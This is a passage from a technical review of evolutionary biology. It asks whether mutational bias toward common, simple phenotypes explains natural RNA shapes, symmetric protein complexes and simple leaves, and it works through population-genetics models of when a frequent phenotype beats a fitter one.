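Many important RNAs are much longer than 126 bases. Ghaddar and Dingle repeated the comparison at level 5 with 30,000 random sequences per length, and the agreement declined.

| Bases | Shapes among random sequences | Natural shapes | Share of natural shapes found | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 42 | 35 | 97% | 0.94 |
| 200 | 538 | 575 | 69% | 0.89 |
| 300 | 3,551 | 2,494 | 63% | 0.79 |
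| 400 | 12,149 | 8,738 | 47% | 0.44 |

They plausibly attribute the drop at 400 bases to noise. With 12,149 shapes among 30,000 sequences, a typical shape appears only once or twice, too rarely to estimate its frequency. But natural and random RNA could also agree less at this length, and these samples are too small to distinguish the two explanations.

They also counted structural features in molecules of up to 3,000 bases. Their fitted lines give about 72 helices for a natural RNA of 1,000 bases and about 73 for a random one. Extending the 2015 estimate for uniformly drawn structures to this length gives about 177 helices. Natural and random RNAs differ more in other features, such as bulges, with about 9 in the natural molecule and 13 in the random one.

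These small differences are enough to tell many natural molecules from random ones. Ghaddar and Dingle trained a classifier on the counts of five features and scored it by the probability that it ranks a natural molecule above a random one, where guessing gives 0.5. It scored 0.72 at 100 bases, 0.81 at 400 and 0.86 at 1,000. The score at 1,000 bases was still 0.86 when they made the random set by shuffling the bases of the natural sequences, which keeps their composition the same. A second classifier that can only draw straight boundaries scored nearly as well. Some of this success may come from recognising families of related molecules, since relatives can fall in both the training and the test data, but natural RNA is clearly not just a random sample.

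*Making ends meet or just meeting at the ends?* (2026) gives similar evidence about a different feature, the distance between the two ends of the folded chain. It compares this distance in well-studied RNA families with the averages that a mathematical model predicts. The natural distances were often somewhat smaller and varied much less. Members of a family share ancestry and usually a function, so some of this uniformity is expected.

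### Could the database create the match?

How often a shape appears in a database can depend on what researchers have looked for. At 70 bases, the transfer RNA shape is clearly more common than random sampling predicts, which Dingle and colleagues attribute to scientific interest in the molecule. They argue that such strong biases are unlikely elsewhere, because curators mostly add sequences that are conserved in genomes, and because there is no reason to expect human preferences to reproduce the frequencies of random sequences. They also found similar patterns in a second database, Rfam.

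This answers the worry about researchers' preferences well, but the explanation of the outlier is less convincing. Every cell needs transfer RNA, so it may be common in nature because selection has preserved it. By the logic of the null model, its excess would then be a sign of selection.

Shared ancestry is a more serious problem. Removing exact duplicates leaves thousands of slightly different copies of the same ancestral molecule, and each copy adds to the frequency of its shape. About three quarters of the 70-base entries that the 2015 study took from fRNAdb were transfer RNAs. The 78,075 natural sequences of this length in the later study therefore come from far fewer independent evolutionary events, and the frequencies partly measure how widely each family has spread. The correlation is still striking, but its statistical significance is hard to judge without correcting for ancestry.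 The result that natural shapes are easy to find depends less on these counts, since a shape needs to appear only once.

### Predicted folds on both sides

The main comparison uses predicted structures for both natural and random RNA. Giegerich and colleagues warn that the predicted lowest-energy structure is frequently not the one the molecule adopts, and the 2015 study cites a figure of about 73% of base pairs predicted correctly by similar software. These errors may bias the comparison, because when the software misfolds a natural sequence, it is probably more likely to predict a common shape than a rare one. That would make natural RNA look more like random RNA than it is.

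Several checks limit this concern:

- In Rfam, the structures come from aligning related sequences, without folding each one separately, and the pattern was similar.
- The 2015 study compared 214 experimentally determined structures with random sequences. Most had a number of stacks within one standard deviation of the random average and far from the average for uniformly drawn structures.
- Including alternative folds with nearly the same energy did not change the 2021 results, and neither did changing the proportion of C and G in the random sequences.

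A second folding program also gave similar distributions in 2015, but it uses the same kind of energy calculation and could share the same errors. Together, the checks make it unlikely that prediction errors produce the whole match. They are weaker evidence for the exact correlations, because the number of stacks is a coarse property and the Rfam results were only qualitatively similar. The folding software cannot handle pseudoknots, in which bases in a loop pair with bases outside it, and the 214 experimental structures excluded them too.

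### What coarse shapes leave out

At 55 bases, Dingle and colleagues obtained similar results at all five levels of coarse-graining, although finding the natural shapes took about ten thousand random sequences at level 5 and ten million at level 1. Johnston and colleagues avoided coarse-graining by using molecules of 30 bases, which are short enough for full structures to repeat. The 40,554 natural sequences had 17,603 of about three million possible structures, and the frequencies of these structures in nature correlated at 0.71 with their frequencies among random sequences. Coarse-graining therefore does not create the match, but it makes the match look closer, partly by reducing sampling noise.

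Level 5 can also hide the effects of selection, because it removes bulges, which are among the features that best distinguish long natural RNAs from random ones. A good match at level 5 shows that natural and random molecules branch in similar ways, but selection may still have altered the details within each arm.

### Is the shape under selection?

The 2015 study argues that structure helps determine what an RNA does. If function depended only on a few bases, selection would leave the overall shape free to drift, and a match with random sequences would be unsurprising. The match remained when the study repeated the comparison using only molecules whose structure is thought to matter, 213 with 55 bases and 172 with 126.

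That answer shows that structure matters, but selection may still favor many shapes about equally. A molecule might need a stable fold that holds a certain site open, and hundreds of shapes might provide one. The 2015 study explains the match in roughly this way: "good enough" structures are abundant, and selection then refines the sequence. On this account, frequency determines which of many similarly fit shapes appears in nature, which is a weaker claim than saying that frequency overrides differences in fitness.

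The hammerhead ribozyme is the best candidate for the stronger claim. It appeared repeatedly in laboratory experiments that selected random RNAs for the ability to cut themselves, and it occurs across all the major groups of life. The 13 natural examples that are 55 bases long have neutral sets close to the typical size for random sequences. Dingle and colleagues suggest that this ribozyme keeps evolving because mutation readily produces it, and that other self-cutting molecules, perhaps equally good, may exist among the structures that mutation almost never produces. The repeated appearance is consistent with this explanation, but also with the hammerhead being the best design of its size.

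Selection may favour the same shapes as mutation does, because frequent shapes have large neutral sets and so tolerate more mutations. This effect is probably smaller than that of mutation, however. Among the 82 molecules that Jörg and colleagues studied, the average share of mutations that left the structure unchanged ranged only from 23% to 52%, while neutral set sizes differed by more than fourteen orders of magnitude. Ghaddar and Dingle reject the possibility that selection has adjusted the folding rules to make useful shapes common, because the rules follow from the chemistry of the bases, which evolution can hardly change.

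These comparisons show that natural RNAs overwhelmingly have shapes that random sequences produce often. They don't show that a frequent shape has prevailed over a fitter one, because none of them measures how well the shapes missing from nature would work. Testing that requires known fitness values, which researchers can assign in population simulations.

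## Does the same bias explain symmetric protein complexes and simple leaves?

About half of the proteins with experimentally determined structures can assemble with copies of themselves, and over 96% of the resulting complexes are symmetric, according to *Functional determinants of protein assembly into homomeric complexes* (Bergendahl and Marsh, 2017). The symmetry is surprising because a single protein has an irregular shape. Similarly, on a larger scale, most flowering plants have leaves with a plain, undivided outline.

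Natural selection could explain why symmetric protein complexes and undivided leaves are common. A bias toward simple outputs could also explain this, because both forms have short descriptions. Unlike the RNA comparisons, the evidence here includes simulations in which researchers set the fitness of every outcome.

### How proteins bind to each other

Two proteins bind when a patch on the surface of one fits a patch on the other. Copies of the same protein can do this in two ways. In face-to-face binding, both copies use the same patch, so the pair has no free patch left. In head-to-tail binding, a patch on one copy meets a different patch on the next. This leaves one free patch at each end, so more copies can join until the chain closes into a ring.

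A ring of six identical proteins needs only two kinds of binding patch, which meet at every joint. Johnston and colleagues call these kinds interface types and use their number as a measure of complexity. A ring of ten also needs two, and a face-to-face pair of identical proteins needs one. An open chain of six different proteins has five joints with two patches each, so it can need ten. Because mutation has to produce each type, the count roughly tracks how many mutations a complex requires.

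Johnston and colleagues applied this measure to 34,287 complexes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. They sorted the complexes into 120 bonding topologies, or patterns of which subunits bind to which. The frequency of a topology fell steeply as its number of interface types rose.

Size might account for some of this decline. *Oligomerization* (2022) reports that most complexes are pairs and that their frequency falls roughly exponentially with size, with similar distributions in bacteria, vertebrates and land plants. But the pattern also held among complexes with six subunits. The most common of these had few interface types and were much more symmetric than the full set of possible six-subunit complexes.

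The archive is not a random sample of proteins. For example, *3D Complex* notes that it under-represents proteins that span cell membranes. Complexes of identical subunits were even more common in Swiss-Prot, a much broader protein database (71–73%), than in the archive after removing near-duplicates (60%). Bergendahl and Marsh nevertheless think that complexes of different proteins are probably more common in cells than in the archive. These complexes are the most likely to be asymmetric, so the archive may exaggerate the preference for symmetry.

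### A model made of sticky tiles

An archive cannot separate what mutation produces from what selection keeps. Johnston and colleagues therefore turned to the polyomino model, which represents proteins as square tiles with sticky edges. Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues (2014), in *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*, describe the map in detail. In the version that Johnston and colleagues mostly used, it works as follows:

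1. The genotype is a string of 384 binary digits. Every six digits encode a number from 0 to 63, and every four numbers label the sides of one tile, clockwise from the top. This gives 16 tiles.
2. Label 1 sticks to 2, 3 sticks to 4, and so on up to 61 and 62. Labels 0 and 63 stick to nothing.
3. Assembly starts with one copy of the first tile on an empty grid. The computer lists every position where another tile, in some rotation, would stick to a tile already there. It picks one of these at random and adds the tile. The supply of each tile is unlimited.
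4. The process repeats until no more tiles can stick. The computer runs the whole assembly 20 times and rejects the genotype if the runs give different shapes or if the shape outgrows a 16 × 16 grid.

For example, suppose the first tile has the labels 1, 2, 0 and 0, and no other tile sticks to it. The 2 on its right side sticks to the 1 on a second copy, which is rotated a quarter turn to fit. The third and fourth copies are each rotated a further quarter turn. The fourth also sticks to the first, which completes a two-by-two square with no sticky sides exposed. If the labels are 1, 0, 2 and 0 instead, the sticky sides are opposite each other and the copies form an endless line.

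A mutation can also make real proteins assemble without limit instead of forming a finite complex. In sickle-cell disease, a change to one amino acid gives haemoglobin a new sticky patch, and the molecules join into long fibres. Greenbury and colleagues built a tile model of haemoglobin in which changing one label from 0 to 6 makes a finite shape grow without limit.

### Seventeen shapes out of thirteen million

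Johnston and colleagues then evolved populations of 100 genotypes. A shape of s tiles had fitness 1/(|s − 16| + 1), so every 16-tile shape had fitness 1, while a shape of 15 or 17 tiles had fitness 1/2. Rejected genotypes had fitness 0. In each generation, the computer drew 100 parents with probabilities proportional to fitness, copied them, and flipped on average one digit per ten genotypes.

There are 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes. Five have all the symmetries of a square, and another twelve look the same after a quarter turn but not in a mirror. If all the shapes were equally likely, these 17 would make up about 0.00013% of the results, but they made up about 30% of the shapes that became fixed (spread through the whole population). Selection explains why the populations settled on 16 tiles, but not the preference for these 17 shapes, because all 16-tile shapes were equally fit.

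Mutation can explain why symmetric protein complexes are common. Johnston and colleagues sampled 100 million random genotypes, and the frequency of each 16-tile shape in this sample closely predicted how often that shape became fixed. The arrival-of-the-frequent argument predicts this result.

The pattern was similar at other mutation rates and when each shape had a random fitness. But Johnston and colleagues drew new fitness values for every run, so no shape had a consistent advantage. The simulations therefore show that bias can determine which of several equally fit shapes evolves, and that it still has an effect when fitness varies randomly, but not what happens when an asymmetric shape is reliably fitter.

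The relationship between frequency and the number of interface types was also very similar in the tiles and the protein archive. Johnston and colleagues say the match is probably this close partly by chance, since the model is so simple. The match is better evidence that proteins show the same general trend than that the tiles capture how proteins evolve.

### The yeast cell cycle

The argument should also apply to phenotypes that aren't shapes. One example comes from a model of the yeast cell cycle. Much as in the circadian clock test, Johnston and colleagues tried five million random parameter combinations and recorded the concentration curve of one protein complex that helps to control cell division. The curve for normal yeast was the simplest and most frequent.

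However, the result is limited evidence that bias explains why yeast has its particular cycle. All the parameters were within a factor of four of their normal values, so a cycle that tolerates moderate changes would be common in the sample even if it were rare among all possible settings. Selection may have favoured such tolerance. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other curves might not support cell division, so the study does not show that yeast had equally good alternatives.

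### Why selection might favour symmetry

Biochemists explained the symmetry of protein complexes long before anyone proposed a bias toward simplicity. *Automated evaluation of quaternary structures from protein crystals* recounts an argument from Monod, Wyman and Changeux that symmetry prevents runaway growth. A head-to-tail chain of identical proteins has a free binding patch at each end, so it keeps growing unless it closes into a ring. A face-to-face pair has no free patch, so it stops growing. A stable complex of identical proteins therefore has to be symmetric.

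This largely accounts for the figure of over 96%, which covers only complexes of identical proteins. It does not explain why cells so often build complexes from identical proteins, even though different proteins could form a finite asymmetric complex. It also cannot explain the tile results, because although runaway growth has zero fitness in the model, all 13 million of the 16-tile shapes are finite.

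Symmetric complexes may also be common because they are more stable. Bergendahl and Marsh cite simulations and laboratory evolution experiments in which symmetric arrangements were the most stable, at least for pairs. Selection may favour stable complexes, but stability could also affect which complexes mutation produces. If most asymmetric contacts are too weak to hold, the complexes available to selection will already be mostly symmetric. In the tile model, all bonds are equally strong and permanent, so its bias toward symmetry must have another source. Both causes could operate in real proteins.

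Some proposed advantages of symmetry rest on the same facts as the argument from bias. *Modeling and Structure Determination of Homo-Oligomeric Proteins* lists coding efficiency as a benefit of repeated subunits, because they let a cell build a large protein from less stored information. Johnston and colleagues use the same economy to explain why mutations readily produce symmetric complexes. Since both explanations depend on this economy, it cannot show whether selection or mutation is responsible for the symmetry.

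The best evidence for selection comes from the complexes' functions. Bergendahl and Marsh sorted 7,290 complexes of identical proteins by symmetry and looked for functions unusually common in each group.

| Arrangement | Share of complexes | Functions that are unusually common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twofold: mostly pairs that look the same after a half turn | 66.3% | building larger molecules from small ones; copying DNA into RNA |
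| Dihedral: usually two rings joined face to face, or several pairs joined together | 19.9% | metabolism |
| Cyclic: rings of three or more | 8.9% | transport through membranes |
| Cubic: hollow shells, typically of 12, 24 or 60 copies | 1.1% | storing iron |
| Helical or asymmetric | 3.8% | signalling, though many of these structures are probably errors |

Some of these links have simple geometric explanations. A ring can surround a channel through a membrane, and a twofold pair fits DNA sites that read the same on both strands. Bergendahl and Marsh connect dihedral complexes with allosteric regulation, in which binding at one site of a protein changes its behaviour at another. In haemoglobin, for example, oxygen bound to one subunit affects how strongly the others bind it. Bergendahl and Marsh suggest that face-to-face contacts help transmit such changes, because a change in shape on one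 side of the contact breaks the symmetry and an identical change on the other side restores it. Allosteric proteins were most over-represented among dihedral complexes of four subunits, which have only face-to-face contacts.

These associations make it likely that selection influences which kind of symmetry a protein has. They are weaker evidence about why asymmetry is rare, because most of the comparisons are between kinds of symmetry. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a protein may have formed a dihedral complex by chance and acquired allosteric regulation later. Greenbury and colleagues note that the tile model can account for the preference for dihedral over cyclic complexes of four subunits, even though it doesn't include regulation. Bergendahl and Marsh accept that differences between complexes may often have no adaptive explanation.

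Johnston and colleagues conclude that bias is the main reason for the symmetry of protein complexes, rather than "some as yet undiscovered adaptive process". But adaptive explanations are already known. Symmetry may have been selected because it prevents runaway growth or adds stability, and the archive data do not rule out either explanation. The case for bias is strongest in explaining why complexes with few interface types are so common, including those made of more than one kind of protein.

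### When asymmetry is useful

In their 2022 letter *Symmetry and asymmetry in biological structures*, Ocklenburg and Mundorf called this view "too one-sided" because it leaves out selection for asymmetry. Their main example is the human brain. In a large imaging study, 91.1% of cortical regions differed in surface area between the left and right sides, and 76.5% differed in thickness. Ocklenburg and Mundorf argue that specialised halves can do more tasks at once, use less energy because circuits aren't duplicated, and interfere less with each other in controlling movement.

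The American Physical Society describes a theoretical model by Seoane that supports part of this argument. In the model, the best neural circuit is always either fully mirror-symmetric or confined to one side, and a more complex task can make the one-sided circuit the better option.

In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues agreed that asymmetry is often useful, but added that symmetry is only a special case of simplicity. The branching of a lung, for example, follows a simple repeated rule without being symmetric. The theory is therefore compatible with asymmetric organs, but it is also harder to test on them because the test requires a measure of how complex an organ is.

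The reply offers two predictions. The first is that early forms in a lineage should be simpler than later ones, because rare complex forms take longer to evolve. The second is that random mutations should simplify structures more often than they complicate them. The first does not distinguish the theory well from its rivals, since selection could also build up complexity from a simple start. The second is more useful because researchers can test it without knowing which forms are fitter.

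### Leaves on the evolutionary tree

Leaf shape can be used to test this prediction in a whole organ. Johnston and colleagues had warned that the bias may be weak in traits that many genes affect, so it might not appear in leaves. In *Developmental bias explains the evolutionary trend towards simple leaf shapes*, Malone, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared how often leaves became simpler during evolution with how often random mutations simplify them in a computer model.

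They sorted 8,911 images of preserved plants into four categories: unlobed, lobed, dissected (deeply cut) and compound (divided into separate leaflets). They then labelled the tips of evolutionary trees with these shapes. They used five labelled trees in all, including one from an earlier study by Geeta and colleagues, in which 76% of 560 flowering plants had unlobed leaves. For each tree, they estimated a rate for each of the twelve possible changes between categories, choosing the rates that best accounted for the shapes of living plants. In all five trees, the estimated rate of change to unlobed leaves was higher than the rate of change from unlobed leaves to other shapes.

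These rates are per lineage, so they do not imply that complex leaves are disappearing. If 80% of lineages have unlobed leaves, a complex leaf can become unlobed at four times the rate of the reverse change while the proportions stay constant.

The growth model by Runions and colleagues simulates how veins extend and push the edge of the leaf outward. Tissue normally fills the gaps between veins, but growth-regulating substances at the edge can prevent this and leave a notch. A complex leaf needs several of these processes to work together. Experiments on the plant thale cress support this: activating either of two genes alone produced lobed leaves, while activating both produced compound leaves. When Malone and colleagues varied two corresponding parameters in the model, 20 of 25 combinations gave unlobed leaves, four gave compound leaves and one gave a dissected leaf.

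For the main test, they started with 48 varied leaves, 32 of them complex, and made small random changes to 100 of the model's 122 parameters. They ran five sequences of 320 changes from each leaf. They rejected physically implausible leaves, such as those with veins growing outside the blade, but otherwise applied no selection. Depending on how they scaled the changes, 73% or 76% of the 76,800 resulting leaves were unlobed. The share of unlobed leaves settled just below 80% whatever the starting shape. This agreed with the predictions from the evolutionary trees within their margins of error.

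The agreement is impressive because Malone and colleagues did not adjust the mutations to fit the trees, but it is limited to the division between unlobed leaves and all others. The rates of change among lobed, dissected and compound leaves matched poorly, and the estimates of these rates also differed from tree to tree. Malone and colleagues suggest that selection may matter more in these changes, or that the model may be less reliable for complex shapes.

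### What the reviewers doubted

eLife published two anonymous reviews of the first version of *Developmental bias explains the evolutionary trend towards simple leaf shapes*, together with replies. One reviewer pointed out that a random walk in some 100 dimensions tends to drift into whichever region has the largest volume, regardless of biology. Would a toy model with arbitrary categories do the same if the "simple" category were largest?

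Malone and colleagues replied that differences in volume are what they mean by bias. A simple leaf needs fewer finely tuned parameters, so more combinations produce it. This answers much of the objection, because although the drift is a general property of random walks, the growth model gives unlobed leaves their large volume. The result still depends on how well steps in the model represent real mutations. The reviewer noted that a real mutation may change several parameters at once, whereas the simulation changed them one at a time. Malone and colleagues expect the bias to survive such mutations, but they have not measured how much it would change.

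The same reviewer questioned the automatic classifier, which agreed with classification by eye on only 78.5% of 200 sampled leaves. Most disagreements involved lobed leaves. Agreement rose to 90% when leaves were classified only as unlobed or not, the distinction that matters most for the main result.

The other reviewer asked why complex leaves exist at all if simple ones are so much easier to produce, and why plants would lose complex leaves if selection had favoured them. Malone and colleagues answered that mutation still produces complex leaves, though less often, so a stable minority would exist even without selection. They describe their result as showing "sufficiency rather than exclusivity", meaning that mutation and development are enough to produce the observed pattern, but selection may contribute too.

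Leaf shape could plausibly affect a plant's fitness, since it can influence temperature, water transport, light capture and insect damage. Malone and colleagues note that the strength of these effects in nature is unclear and that leaf size often predicts a plant's ecology better than shape does. Their reply explains how complex leaves could persist without being useful. It does not show whether plants would still lose complex leaves that gave them an advantage, because every viable leaf in the simulation had the same fitness.

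## When does a common phenotype win over a fitter one?

In 1904, the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries wrote that natural selection may explain the survival of the fittest but "cannot explain the arrival of the fittest". In *The Arrival of the Frequent* (2014), Schaper and Louis argued that the fittest may never arrive, because a more common phenotype may take over first.

Cowperthwaite and colleagues had already proposed a similar idea in 2008, the "ascent of the abundant", in which evolution arrives at RNA structures with large neutral sets even when other structures are fitter. Schaper and Louis added a calculation of how long each phenotype takes to appear in a population, which can be used to estimate when a common phenotype should beat a fitter one.

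### The wait for a new phenotype

The calculation uses the Wright–Fisher model. As in the tile simulations, each generation consists of N mutated copies of parents drawn according to their fitness. If each of the L bases in a copy changes with a small probability u, the population gets about N × L × u new mutants per generation.

Suppose that everyone starts with the same phenotype. Let φ be the probability that a mutation produces some other phenotype p, averaged over all the genotypes in the starting neutral set. On average, NLuφ individuals with phenotype p then appear in each generation. The probability that none appears in T generations is about e^(−NLuφT). Setting this to one half gives the median discovery time:

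T = ln 2 / (NLuφ), or about 0.69 / (NLuφ).

For example, a population of 1,000 with genomes of 1,000 bases and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁷ per base gets one new mutant every ten generations. A phenotype with φ = 10⁻³ has a median discovery time of about 7,000 generations. If φ is 10⁻⁶, the median is about 7 million. The fitness of p does not enter the formula because selection cannot favor a phenotype before it appears.

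The formula assumes that the population samples mutations from the whole neutral set. This is reasonable when NLu is much greater than 1, because the population then contains many different genotypes. When NLu is much less than 1, nearly all individuals have the same genotype, and only the phenotypes one mutation away from it can appear. Other phenotypes can appear only after the population drifts to a new genotype.

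How quickly it drifts does not depend on its size. Let ρ be the fraction of mutations that are neutral. A population gets NLuρ neutral mutants per generation, and each has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing all the others, so N cancels and a new genotype takes over about every 1/(Luρ) generations. An RNA genotype has 3L neighbours, because each base can change to any of three others, and on average 3Lφ of these have phenotype p. If the population is large enough to try every neighbour before it moves on, the median discovery time is

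T = ln 2 / (3L²uρφ).

This is the previous formula with N replaced by 3Lρ. For a molecule of 20 bases in which half of all mutations are neutral, 3Lρ is 30. A million identical individuals would therefore find a rare phenotype no faster than 30 individuals who each explored a different part of the neutral set. If the population is smaller than 3Lρ, it usually drifts to a new genotype before trying all the neighbours, and the previous formula applies.

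In every case, the waiting time is inversely proportional to φ, so it varies by as many orders of magnitude as φ does.

### Testing the formula on RNA

Schaper and Louis tested this with RNA molecules of 20 bases. They started populations of 100 on a connected piece of a neutral set containing about 460 million genotypes. Single mutations from this piece lead to 8,639 of the 11,219 possible phenotypes. The most frequent ones appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the accessible phenotypes had still not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimated that finding all of them would take over 10¹³ generations. Discovery times therefore span ten orders of magnitude, even for a molecule much shorter than most natural RNAs.

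The populations found new phenotypes more slowly than either formula predicts, because neighbouring genotypes tend to have similar neighbours and each neutral step therefore reveals fewer new phenotypes. Schaper and Louis corrected for this by multiplying N by 0.07. This single correction fitted all the phenotypes well, although discovery times still varied about tenfold among phenotypes with very similar values of φ. The value of φ ranked the phenotypes well but gave only a rough estimate of when each would appear.

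### Two contests with known fitness

The long wait for a rare phenotype to appear matters only if another phenotype can take over in the meantime. To test this, Schaper and Louis had two RNA structures of 12 bases compete. Both were fitter than the starting structure, and no single mutation could turn one into the other. Mutation produced the common structure with probability 0.067 and the rare one with probability 0.0015, a ratio of about 45 to 1. They gave the common structure a fitness advantage of 0.2% over the starting structure, which in a population of 1,000 makes a single mutant only about four times as likely to take over as a neutral one. They then raised the rare structure's advantage and recorded which structure became fixed first.

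The common structure was much more likely to win, even when the rare one was much fitter. At higher mutation rates, the rare structure appeared more often before the contest ended. The odds can be more uneven than in this contest, since a ratio of 45 is small for the 20-base map.

Martin and colleagues ran a similar contest with Dawkins's biomorphs. Mutation turned the starting figure into one target with probability 0.0097 and into the other with probability 0.00019, about 50 times less often. All other figures had zero fitness. The populations had 500 members and gained about one mutant every two generations. Martin and colleagues tried many combinations of fitness advantages for the two targets, always making the rarer target fitter, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

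In most runs, the rarer phenotype had not appeared by the time the common one took over. The rarer phenotype's fitness advantage had no effect on whether it appeared in time. It appeared slightly more often when the common phenotype's advantage was only 2%, because the common phenotype then took longer to spread. When the rarer phenotype did appear, it usually won. It therefore lost mainly because it did not appear in time, as the discovery-time argument predicts.

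Both contests show that a common phenotype can beat a fitter one. They don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the competitors and made everything else unfit or nearly so. Many pairs of phenotypes also differ little in frequency. Roughly nine million of the ten million biomorphs have only two genotypes each, and these probably include most of the elaborate figures that Dawkins used as illustrations. Mutation would hardly favour one of these biomorphs over another.

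### When does the fitter phenotype win?

Suppose two phenotypes, A and B, are both fitter than the current one. A has φ = 10⁻³ and a fitness advantage of 1%. B has φ = 10⁻⁶ and an advantage of 10%. B's advantage is ten times as large as A's, but mutation produces A a thousand times as often.

Most new mutants disappear by chance within a few generations, even if they are fitter. In the Wright–Fisher model, the probability that a single mutant with a small advantage s eventually takes over a large population is about 2s. This gives about 2% for A and somewhat under 20% for B. If mutants are so rare that each one either disappears or takes over before the next arrives, the odds that A becomes fixed first are

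(φ_A × s_A) / (φ_B × s_B) = (10⁻³ × 0.01) / (10⁻⁶ × 0.10) = 100.

A therefore wins about 100 times as often as B. Making B fitter has a limited effect because a B mutant's chance of taking over cannot exceed 100%. Even if that chance were 100%, A would still win about 20 times as often as B.

But when mutants are abundant, A and B can be present at the same time. B then replaces A because it grows faster, no matter how many A mutants there are. The table gives rough estimates of how often B wins in populations of different sizes, with 1,000 bases and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁷ per base. The estimates assume that B can arise only from the original phenotype and that both phenotypes arise at steady average rates.

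| Population size | New mutants per generation | A appears | B appears | B wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | every 10,000 generations | every 10 million generations | about 1% |
| 1 million | 100 | every 10 generations | every 10,000 generations | about 3% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | every generation | every 1,000 generations | about 20% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 10 times per generation | every 100 generations | almost 90% |
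| 1 billion | 100,000 | 100 times per generation | every 10 generations | nearly always |

In the larger populations, A needs about 1,000 generations to spread, and B wins if a B mutant arises during this time and escapes early extinction. The outcome therefore depends on how often B appears compared with how long A takes to spread. In a population of a million, B almost always arises too late, even though the population contains many genotypes and A appears every ten generations. If B were a thousand times rarer still, A would usually win even in a population of a billion.

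Population geneticists call the conditions in the top row strong selection and weak mutation. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes evolution here as an adaptive walk, in which the whole population moves from one genotype to a fitter neighbour at each step. In some versions, the population always moves to the fittest neighbour. A large difference in φ makes that assumption unrealistic, because the population will usually take whichever improvement appears first.

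### Changing environments

If the environment stays the same for long enough, the population has time to find B. But the environment may change again before then, and B may no longer be useful.

If A and B are advantageous for 100,000 generations in the table's population of 1,000, A will appear about ten times, which gives it an 18% chance of taking over. B has only a 1% chance of appearing and about a 0.2% chance of taking over. If each new environment favours a different set of phenotypes, the population will repeatedly adapt through the common ones, and most of the rare ones will never appear while they are advantageous. Schaper and Louis conclude that many highly adaptive phenotypes may remain undiscovered for this reason.

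A diverse population can adapt more readily because it may already contain a phenotype when the environment begins to favour it. In one simulation, a population of 1,000 gained 120 mutants per generation, and phenotypes with φ above 1/120 typically appeared within the first two generations. Selection can act on these phenotypes immediately, so differences in φ among them matter little.

### Bursts of the same mutant

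The odds of 100 to 1 assume that A and B each arrive at a steady average rate. Martin and colleagues found that this assumption is often wrong when nearly all of the population has the same genotype. They call a genotype a portal to a phenotype if a single mutation can produce that phenotype from it. A population at a portal produces the phenotype repeatedly, but once it drifts away, the phenotype may not appear for a very long time.

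The expected number of times that one particular mutant appears before the population drifts to a new genotype is about

M = N / (3Lρ).

For a population of 100,000 and a gene of 1,000 bases, M is about 67 if half of all mutations are neutral.

Martin and colleagues simulated 1,000 RNA molecules of 12 bases and counted how often a given structure appeared in each period of 3,000 generations. If the appearances had been independent, most counts would have been within one standard deviation of the average, but only 0.18% were. The count was below this range in 73% of the periods and above it in 27%. The clustering was stronger than in a map with randomly assigned phenotypes, because RNA portals tend to be close together in the neutral set.

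Bursts reduce the value of being fitter. A mutant with a 2% chance of taking over will probably fail if it appears once but succeed if it appears several hundred times. Once the advantage is greater than about 1/M, the phenotype is likely to take over during its first burst, and a larger advantage adds little. When Martin and colleagues increased a phenotype's advantage about a hundredfold, the average time until it became fixed fell by a factor of 62 with steady arrivals, but by only 2.6 on the RNA map, where most of the wait was for the population to reach a portal.

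They then had two structures compete whose mutation probabilities differed by a factor of 32. The rarer structure's success still rose with its fitness advantage, but much less than the formula for steady arrivals predicts. For A and B, bursts large enough to make either phenotype nearly certain to take over would raise the odds in favour of A from about 100 to 1 toward 1,000 to 1, the ratio of their mutation probabilities.

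Bursts also occurred in lattice proteins and biomorphs, so they do not depend on the details of RNA folding. Their importance in living organisms is uncertain. They occur only when the population is large compared with the length of the gene but new mutants are rare. Martin and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that vertebrate genes of up to about 1,000 bases meet this condition, while most microbes have too many mutants. Evolution experiments usually use microbes, so bursts are hard to test. An experimenter would also have to record mutants as they arise, including those that disappear almost immediately.

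### High mutation rates

At very high mutation rates, A gains a different advantage, known as the survival of the flattest. Common phenotypes tend to tolerate more mutations, so their offspring are more likely to keep the parent's phenotype. B may therefore not always win once mutation is abundant enough, although the table suggests that it should.

Suppose that half of A's mutations are neutral but only a fifth of B's are, and that every mutant that loses its phenotype dies. With U mutations per genome per generation, A's effective growth rate is 1.01 × e^(−0.5U) and B's is 1.10 × e^(−0.8U). B grows faster when U is below about 0.28. Above that, B loses so many offspring to lethal mutations that A replaces it, even though an individual with phenotype B is fitter.

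Schaper and Louis saw this effect in their 12-base contest at high mutation rates, when the rare structure's advantage was not too large. Both effects favour common phenotypes, but the arrival of the frequent occurs when B is absent while A spreads, whereas in the survival of the flattest B is present and loses because it cannot maintain itself. For a given pair of phenotypes, the fitter one may win at intermediate mutation rates, which are high enough for it to appear in time but low enough for it to persist.

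### Can the population move on to B later?

Both contests ended when one phenotype had taken over. In the RNA and biomorph examples, no single mutation leads from the common phenotype to the fitter one, so the population would have to return to its less fit starting phenotype, which selection makes unlikely. Such moves do happen over extremely long periods. Theories based on free fitness, which combines a phenotype's fitness with its number of genotypes, describe the eventual balance. The arrival of the frequent concerns what happens long before that balance is reached.

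If mutation can turn A directly into B, the population may pass through A and eventually reach B by a series of improvements, however rare B is among random genotypes. This was Dawkins's original point about biomorphs. Only four of 46 million genotypes produce a beetle-shaped figure that Martin and colleagues examined, and the shortest path they show to it from a single dot takes 13 mutations. Random mutation alone would almost never follow this path, but selection could if every change along it were an improvement.

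That condition is demanding, but neutral mutations make it easier to meet. A population that drifts through neutral sets can get from the dot to the beetle with fewer changes of phenotype, so fewer intermediate figures have to be fitter than the one before. The large neutral sets that give common phenotypes an early advantage can therefore also help a population leave them.

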